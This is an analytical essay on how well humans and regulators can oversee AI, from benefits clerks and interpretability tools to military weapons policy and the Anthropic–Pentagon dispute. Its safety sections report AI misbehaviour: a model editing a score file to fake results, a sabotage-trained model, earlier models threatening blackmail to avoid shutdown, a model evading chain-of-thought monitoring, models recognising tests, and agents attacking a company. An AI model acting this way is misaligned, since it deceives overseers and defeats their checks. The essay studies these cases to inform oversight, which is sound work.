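In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, because they follow bad advice from the algorithms, override good advice, and have trouble telling the two apart. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because a promise of human review makes a faulty system seem safe to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor blame the reviewer when it fails.

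A reviewer can be diligent and still barely reduce errors. In a hypothetical example, the benefits tool drafts 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. The clerk reviews them all and catches 20 of the errors, but she also overturns 19 correct drafts, which leaves 49 wrong decisions. The office can truthfully tell Congress that a person reviewed every case, even though 333 hours of review, at twenty minutes a file, reduced the number of errors by only one.

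She overturned only 2% of the 950 correct drafts, but those 19 mistakes cancel most of what she achieved. If the vendor improves the tool and she works exactly as before, the result gets worse.

| Invented example, per 1,000 drafts | Original tool | Improved tool |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the drafts | 50 | 10 |
| Errors the clerk catches (40%) | 20 | 4 |
| Correct drafts she overturns (2%) | 19 | about 20 |
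| Errors after her review | 49 | about 26 |

With the improved tool, the office would make fewer errors if it sent out the drafts unread. A real clerk might adjust by overturning fewer drafts, but then she would probably also catch fewer errors.

The totals don't reflect that some errors do more harm than others. If the clerk's 20 catches restored benefits to people who needed them, and her 19 mistakes paid people who were slightly over the income limit, many would think her 333 hours of work worthwhile. An applicant may also value having a person to argue with, and a clerk can refuse an unlawful instruction. These are good reasons to employ her, but an agency that relies on them should not also claim that she makes the tool accurate.

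Green proposed that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works, and that the public then have a chance to review and approve the plan. He did not want agencies to dismiss their reviewers and trust the algorithm. In FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, Arthur Sidney, a lawyer and former congressional chief of staff, similarly argues that federal agencies should decide before deployment who has the power to suspend a system. His reason is that a reviewer may lack the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge it.

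Green's demand for evidence would slow adoption, and a small agency might struggle to meet it. But a basic test is not difficult. The benefits office could take a few hundred old cases whose correct outcome it knows, and compare the errors the tool makes alone with those that remain after a clerk has reviewed its drafts at her normal pace. M-25-21 requires suitable oversight but not this comparison, and without it the office cannot tell which column of the table describes it.

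### Remedies with some evidence behind them

Bastani and colleagues gave another group of students a version of the tutor that offered hints instead of answers. These students improved even more on the practice problems, by 127%, and on the later exam they did about as well as students who had never had AI. Both versions used the same underlying model, so a company could make this change without training a new one. The trial might have missed a small deficit, so it does not prove that hints remove the harm entirely.

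AI can also evaluate people's work rather than do it for them. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues with 968 participants, people practised responding to others with empathy and AI evaluated their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, an unusually large gain. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a learning tool whose users made immediate gains about 0.56 standard deviations larger than those of people using an ordinary assistant. Because this comparison was between two AI tools, it does not show that either is better than studying without AI.

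One remedy is to make reviewers think before they see the AI's answer. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested several such designs, including one that required people to make their own decision first. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which may be why few products use them. In the benefits office, the clerk could record her own decision on some files before the draft appeared. This would also keep her in practice, though it would save less time.

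Managers can plant known errors, much as airports project images of fake weapons into the bags that security staff are screening. This could help because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. In 2007 the researchers found that short sessions with many targets and immediate feedback partly solved the problem, helping volunteers keep finding targets after these became rare again. Reading a benefits file is a different task from searching an image, so an agency would need to run its own trial. Even if planting errors didn't help, the trial would measure the clerks' error rate. The agency would need to remove the planted files before anyone acted on them.

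Regular practice without AI is the remedy closest to what Bainbridge proposed for plant operators. The Decoder reported that experts called for such practice, along with training and performance monitoring, after the Polish study, but neither colonoscopy study tested a practice schedule. The Norwegian study came closest. Its doctors went back to working entirely without the software and showed no clear loss, but there was no comparison group that kept using it. An employer who tries regular practice will also have to make sure that people don't use AI during it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway.

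## How well developers understand their own models

If a benefits office cannot tell why its AI tool denied an applicant, it can ask the vendor, and the vendor can ask the company that trained the model. That company will know how the model scores on hundreds of tests, but rather little about why it gave this applicant this answer. American policy relies heavily on developers' reports, which can cover only what developers are able to observe. California's law depends on developers noticing and disclosing incidents, and CAISI tests the models that companies agree to share.

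### Tracing one answer

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed attempts to explain a commercial model's answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model then on sale. It correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model had reached the answer by first identifying the state as Texas or had memorised a similar sentence.

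Looking at individual neurons, the model's small processing units, does not settle this, because most of them respond to many unrelated things. The researchers instead worked in three steps:

1. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate the model's neurons. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive, and each tends to represent one concept, such as Texas. This network had 30 million of them. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it.
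2. They calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another on this prompt, drew the result as a graph, and removed the weak links. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A shortcut that skipped Texas also contributed.
3. They tested the graph on the real model. They suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model now answered "Sacramento".

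The third step provides most of the evidence, because the graph describes only the imitation. If the model had memorised the sentence, replacing Texas with California should not have produced the capital of California.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even those explanations cover a small part of what the model did. The method imitates the model imperfectly, so each graph includes "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, for the activity it failed to reproduce. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that researchers needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. A benefits application with its attachments may contain thousands of words.

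A regulator who asked why the tool denied a particular applicant could therefore expect, at best, a partial explanation of a much shorter version of the case. If a company offers one persuasive graph, the regulator should ask how many other prompts the company tried.

### Reading words the model did not write

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a method that needs fewer resources but gives less detail. They looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to use a particular word later. A model processes text in successive stages, or layers. At each layer, they calculated how a slight change in the internal activity would alter the model's later output, and averaged the result over 1,000 pieces of text. This average is a Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives, so they call the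 tool the Jacobian lens. The lens produces a ranked list of words for any moment in the model's processing.

Anthropic's plain summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

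These patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the strongest of them, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it almost completely lost the ability to reason in several steps.

Anthropic has also used the lens in safety checks. In an audit before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held the score. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values. An auditor could have caught the edit by comparing the files, so the lens mainly added evidence that it was not an innocent mistake. The lens revealed more about a model that colleagues had deliberately trained to sabotage code, although the researchers already knew about that training. Words such as "secretly" and "fraud"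 appeared in the lens at the start of the model's replies to ordinary coding requests, even where the code looked unremarkable.

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the lens would reveal every dangerous plan. It can show only concepts that fit in a single vocabulary item, and some of the lists it produces make no sense to people. Well-practised behaviour can also bypass it. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but kept writing in Spanish. The lens might also miss a harmful habit that training had reinforced strongly enough.

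Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core results on another company's model. In his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), he expects the lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He thinks it will help auditors form hypotheses more than confirm them, and says that basically no existing interpretability technique reliably flags everything important. A regulator could reasonably investigate a model because an alarming word appears in the list, but should not treat the absence of alarming words as evidence that the model is safe.

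### Amodei's targets and the sceptics

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, that his company aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

He acknowledged that much work remained. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the researchers had found at most 3% of them. He was encouraged by an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

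By October 2026, Anthropic had a cheap tool that helped with real audits. The company had not shown that it could reliably detect most problems, which would require a list of problems and a published rate of misses and false alarms. The first target looks out of reach for January, though a generous reading of "by 2027" would allow another year. A greater worry than the missed date is that, by Amodei's own estimates, companies could be deploying AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" several years before anyone can scan it. He thought such AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

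Some researchers doubt that the scan will ever be developed. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), argued that a large model may be too complex to explain briefly enough for a person to follow, and that researchers would do better to study its behaviour at a higher level. In the same year, Nanda's own team reported that a popular tool for finding features was worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler method, and the team made that line of work a lower priority.

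The sceptics are probably right to doubt that models can be explained completely. Their case against narrower uses is weaker, because an auditor looking for signs of deception does not need to understand how the model writes rhymes. The July 2026 results are also good evidence that looking inside a model can reveal useful information.

Amodei argued that governments should not yet require companies to scan their models, because nobody could say what such a law should require. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. His reasoning is sound, although he runs a company that the law would cover. If scans were compulsory but their miss rate was unknown, companies could display certificates that meant very little. Disclosure would be more useful if it also covered failures, such as the share of prompts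 for which researchers could not explain the model's response. In its 2025 action plan, the White House took a similar view of how little anyone understands AI models, and recommended research without requiring anything of developers.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Until interpretability improves, developers rely heavily on a model's chain of thought. They have good technical reason to take it seriously, because a model can perform only a limited number of steps before it produces each word. To reason for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so on hard problems some of its reasoning happens in text that people can read. Developers have other AI systems read this text and flag anything suspicious.

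But the model can also reason without writing, as the spider example shows, and what it writes can be wrong. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of Lindsey and colleagues' work, describes a mathematics problem where the model's written reasoning mentioned using a calculator, but the graph of its internal activity showed that it had guessed.

Researchers have planted hints in multiple-choice questions and measured how often models acknowledge the hints that influence their answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, acknowledged such hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a similar model without reasoning training. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used different hints and reported lower rates, 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for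 Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint can depend more on the type of hint than on the model. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews these experiments, reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Any single percentage for the honesty of a model's reasoning therefore describes one test, and a regulator given such a figure should ask to see the test.

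*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found the same problem without using artificial, planted hints. Researchers can detect it when a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues for it differently each time. Reasoning models did better than other models, but not perfectly.

Chain of thought is still useful for oversight, because investigators can learn a lot from an incomplete record. *Lie to Me* distinguishes faithfulness, which is whether the text matches the process behind the answer, from monitorability, which is roughly whether a reader can use the text to catch the behaviour that matters. In the most serious incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, and reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece together what had happened.

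In mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put their names to a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo recalled when the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The model's system card calls the change a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

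OpenAI stressed that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is good news if the flags were based on the model's actions, but to the extent that they were based on its written reasoning, a model that is harder to monitor would also get fewer flags. A regulator would need to know how many flags were based on actions alone.

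Part of Astra's design also drew criticism. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, reports that some of the model's processing runs repeatedly through the same layers without writing anything down between passes. Studies have found that models using this technique can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computation, so companies have a strong commercial reason to adopt it. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited its use to keep the reasoning readable, but he expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to such design changes. Several critics were less worried about Astra than about competitors who might take the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

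Such a standard would matter for laws already in force. California requires developers to report deception by a model, but the number of reports could fall while deception rises, because developers would notice less of it. A regulator therefore needs to know how well each company's monitoring works before taking a low number of reports as reassuring.

### Tests that models recognise

Regulators could avoid these difficulties by judging a model on its behaviour in tests instead of its reasoning, but this works only if the model behaves the same way outside the tests.

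In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and discovers that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some earlier models threatened blackmail in this situation, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. The Jacobian lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the patterns linked to such words, the model threatened blackmail in some runs.

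Nanda thinks the experiment is confounded. Suppressing the pattern for a word also makes the model less likely to write that word, and a model that has not written that it is in a test may then behave differently. He still expects part of the effect to be real, because the unaltered model avoided blackmail even when it did not mention suspecting a test. So the result does not show how much of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on recognising the test, but it is a reason to doubt the perfect score.

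Other models can recognise tests too. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may well do better.

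Car regulators have faced a similar problem. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring cars on the road. Volkswagen's engineers installed the software deliberately, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. The remedy still carries over reasonably well. A regulator can ask for records of how a model behaved in ordinary use, and for evidence that the developer checked whether the model recognised the tests.

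### Running out of hard tasks

Developers also have trouble measuring how capable their models are. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon" by giving it tasks and recording how long skilled people need for each. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours, however quickly the model works.

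METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to half, to estimate that horizon. By 2026 it was running out of tasks long enough to test the best models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. It estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", which could mean 20 hours or several weeks. If a test set had only six tasks of that length, one lucky success would raise the measured success rate on them by 17 percentage points.

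METR could add longer tasks, but it would have to find skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one, and models might improve before they finished. This is a problem for any law that imposes duties at a measured level of ability. If the threshold were 40 hours, neither a company nor a regulator could reliably show whether a model was above or below it. Until the tests can measure longer tasks reliably, a regulator would do better to treat "at least 16 hours" as meaning that the upper limit is unknown.

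### Models that help build models

Developers are also handing over part of the work of building AI. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure does not measure who decided what to build or how carefully anyone checked the code. Human review thinned out as AI-written code increased at the software company that He and colleagues studied, but we can't tell from the 80% figure whether the same happened at Anthropic.

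A later measure relates more directly to control. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic labels this level AL4, in which Claude leads and people supervise. The estimate does not mean that Claude chooses the company's goals.

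Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic notes that its own models produced the ratings behind the second. If those models apply "leads" too broadly, the share will be too high, and switching to a newer model that applies the word differently can change the share even if the work stays the same. Anthropic's incentives are also mixed, because a high number helps advertise a product that writes code but also invites regulation.

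The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is so large that some of it is probably real, which would affect the rest of what a developer reports. Engineers who supervise work led by Claude may know less about the resulting system than if they had done the work themselves, much as the later operators Bainbridge described knew less about the plant. Companies also use AI to examine AI. Amodei's essay describes using a model to label the features that researchers find inside other models. If a model helps to build its successor and also to check it, the same blind spot could affect both tasks.

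California's rules on internal use do not require companies to report what share of their development is led by their models. A regulator who wanted to rely on Anthropic's 26% figure would need the definition of each level, a random sample of the rated work, and people outside the company to rate that sample again without seeing Claude's answers.

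## Human control of weapons and nuclear command, 2012 to 2026

The Pentagon buys AI models from the same developers and cannot examine their inner workings any better than other customers can. But it has had written rules on human control of weapons since 2012, four years before DARPA began its research on explainable AI.

### What "appropriate" requires

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

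The directive does not ban any type of weapon or require a person to approve each shot. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, American officials said that the appropriate level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that people can exercise this judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander might comply by sending drones to destroy any tank they find in a ten-kilometre square over the next hour, if she has good reason to think the drones will not mistake civilian vehicles for tanks.

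This flexibility has a practical purpose, since a ship's crew cannot approve every shot at a dozen missiles arriving within a minute. But it also lets officials call almost any arrangement appropriate. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

Other parts of the directive are more precise. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions from the operator. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and must make clear how to switch its functions on and off.

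Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff:

| Weapon | Senior reviews |
|---|---|
| Missile that flies to a target an operator selected | None |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself while an operator supervises | None |
| Autonomous jammer that disrupts enemy equipment without lethal force | None |
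| Drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself | Two, before formal development and before fielding |

The deputy secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need. The directive binds the department's own staff, and the department's leaders can rewrite it. Since the defence act for fiscal 2024, they have had to tell Congress about changes within 30 days, but they do not need its consent.

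### Promises about nuclear weapons

In February 2023 the State Department published a non-binding political declaration on military AI and invited other governments to endorse it. More than fifty have done so, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states say they will train personnel to understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias, and will keep the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

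The first version also called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The State Department dropped that sentence from the final version in November 2023. The word "informing" had made the commitment broad enough to cover warning systems, which a president relies on when deciding within minutes whether to launch. Even if a person makes that decision, they could be acting on an AI system's mistake.

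When President Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such statement by the two countries' leaders, but it covered only that decision, and they did not agree on a way to verify it.

The following month, in the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The declaration is part of a statute, but it sets no penalty and requires no inspection or certification.

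The defence act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026 and to report to Congress by the end of January 2027. The committee is to study where advanced AI is heading, including artificial general intelligence, and propose policies for adopting it and managing its risks, but the act gives the committee no power to stop a weapon.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

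These texts dealt with what the government should require of itself, but in 2026 a supplier tried to set its own limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) details the facts, which are mostly undisputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

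That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

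Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The judge later noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential.

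Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes on suppliers who might tamper with what the government buys.

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws of war into American law, and neither gave Anthropic a role in deciding how the military fights. Discovering during an operation that a tool won't do something lawful would also be a practical problem for a commander. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty created when an essential AI vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

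Anthropic's best argument is that an AI system can be unreliable even when its use is lawful. The company had tested Claude and knew more about its failures than the Pentagon did. Directive 3000.09 also requires evidence that an autonomous weapon works, so both sides agreed that reliability had to be shown but disagreed about who should judge it. For these weapons, a warning from Anthropic followed by the Pentagon's own tests would have respected both the company's knowledge and the department's authority. The argument is weaker for mass surveillance, where Anthropic was largely objecting to gaps in the law, which are for Congress to fill.

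Even so, a company can refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers wrong, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, but the designation went much further than that.

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond first. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the statute in her case, which requires that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system.

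On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The statute in that case, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges said they did not disagree with Lin's conclusions.

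That reading could apply to any large AI developer, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. The statute also limits the secretary, who must find that removing a product is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials argue that companies will hesitate to build in safeguards if the Pentagon can punish them for it.

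The courts also drew different conclusions from how little anyone understands these models. The government had given up its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after delivery, and conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that there was no good reason to single Anthropic out. The appeals court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Pentagon currently has to rely on tests and the vendor's word. It would have less need to trust the vendor if inspectors could establish that a model contained no hidden restrictions.

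For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the appeals ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by early December.

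### The June memorandum

On 5 June, before the courts had settled what a vendor may restrict, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that personnel depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

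The rule protects a unit from losing its software in the middle of a fight. It also means that a vendor who discovers a dangerous fault in a deployed model can warn the government but cannot repair the model until someone approves the change. This is reasonable if the agency still has people who can judge the warning quickly, but risky otherwise.

Trump also ordered tests and gave intelligence and defence leaders 120 days to submit standard testing methods. Agencies must use only AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". He defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action, which presumably includes stopping the system.

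Readers disagreed about the memorandum's direction. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) saw the testing rules and the ban on unlawful surveillance as signs of caution. EPIC, a privacy group, considered the memorandum's promises on civil liberties lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

EPIC has the better case on binding limits. Trump rescinded Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. That guidance had prohibited agencies from removing a person from actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. The public text of Trump's memorandum does not replace the prohibition, although a classified annex or another Pentagon policy might. The memorandum makes commanders accountable for lawful use but gives nobody a right to sue.

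Hegseth also had 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. Trump told him to make sure AI systems respect the chain of command, but did not mention human judgment. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in its alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that this could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons.

### Senator Kelly's amendment

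Within days of Trump's order, senators moved to stop the secretary from dropping the directive's main requirement. Mark Kelly of Arizona, a former Navy combat pilot, added language to the Senate's fiscal 2027 defence bill that would preserve "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the amendment would write the 2023 policy into law and effectively override any attempt to remove people from decisions to kill. According to the Arms Control Association, most of the committee's text comes from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts come from one by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

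The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but added detail about what it involves. Operators would need to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end its operation and take manual control. The weapon would have to give them adequate information and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would record failures and near misses, and its operational testing office would check that weapons work in realistic conditions. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

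The requirement to record logic will be hard to meet for a weapon that uses a modern AI model, because the model's written explanations of its decisions are unreliable. Records of the images and data the weapon received would be better evidence for investigators.

The text would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This ban would be binding, unlike the 2024 declaration of policy. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid.

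In June the committee sent the whole bill to the Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it because of its cost and the war with Iran, and Democrats then blocked debate in the full Senate for the same reasons. The House passed its own version in July by 219 to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists an AI incident reporting programme among the House bill's provisions, so the two chambers agree at least that the Pentagon should track AI failures.

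Staff began reconciling the bills in September. In mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the committees' leaders had not yet held their first meeting, and a vote was unlikely before December. The language on human responsibility may or may not be in the final bill, and for now it has no legal force.

### When the operator cannot check

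Even if the Kelly language becomes law and every operator can stop an attack, an operator will still need a reason to do so. In the war with Iran, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. American forces had used both Claude and Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who argued that Maven and the officials behind it bore much more responsibility than Claude. In his account, Maven targeted the school because of old information. The school had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, he said, until 2016 at the latest.

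If Baker is right, an operator could have understood the software perfectly and still approved the strike. She would have needed a recent photograph or a call to someone who knew the area. The benefits clerk similarly needs the payslip more than an explanation of the model, but the operator may have much less time to check.

In a hypothetical example, ten officers each work a twelve-hour shift and receive 600 recommended targets between them. If checking a target against independent evidence takes an hour, they can check 120. As with the benefits drafts, checking a random sample would probably expose a general fault such as an outdated database, but the other 480 strikes would go ahead without that check.

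Human supervision of automated military systems has both failed and succeeded. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries, which operated largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Army had trained crews to trust the software, and they had little time to question it. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a warning that five American missiles were on their way and reported it as a false alarm. He could not examine how the satellite system had produced the warning, but he knew that a real first strike would probably involve far more than five missiles.

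Petrov had a reason to doubt the machine that was independent of it. A rule requiring human judgment can work if operators have independent grounds for doubt, time to think, and permission to refuse. Without those independent grounds, an operator's approval mostly determines whom investigators will blame. Testers could find out whether operators can catch the machine's errors by planting false targets in exercises run at wartime speed and counting how many they reject.

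If an officer rejects too few of a system's recommendations, human judgment has to be applied earlier, when the system's limits are set. A commander can restrict a ship's defensive gun to fast objects approaching the ship because she understands what that limit will exclude. Such a limit is much harder to write for a system that recommends buildings or people as targets from a mass of intelligence reports. For that kind of system, it is safer to slow the recommendations to the pace at which officers can check them and accept that the military will strike fewer targets.

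## The White House turn to voluntary model testing, March to August 2026

About two weeks after Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the White House published its recommendations for a national AI law, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The framework covers seven subjects, including child safety, copyright and job training. Only one bullet point concerns frontier models. In it, the White House asks Congress to make sure that national security agencies can "understand frontier AI model capabilities" and plan for any dangers.

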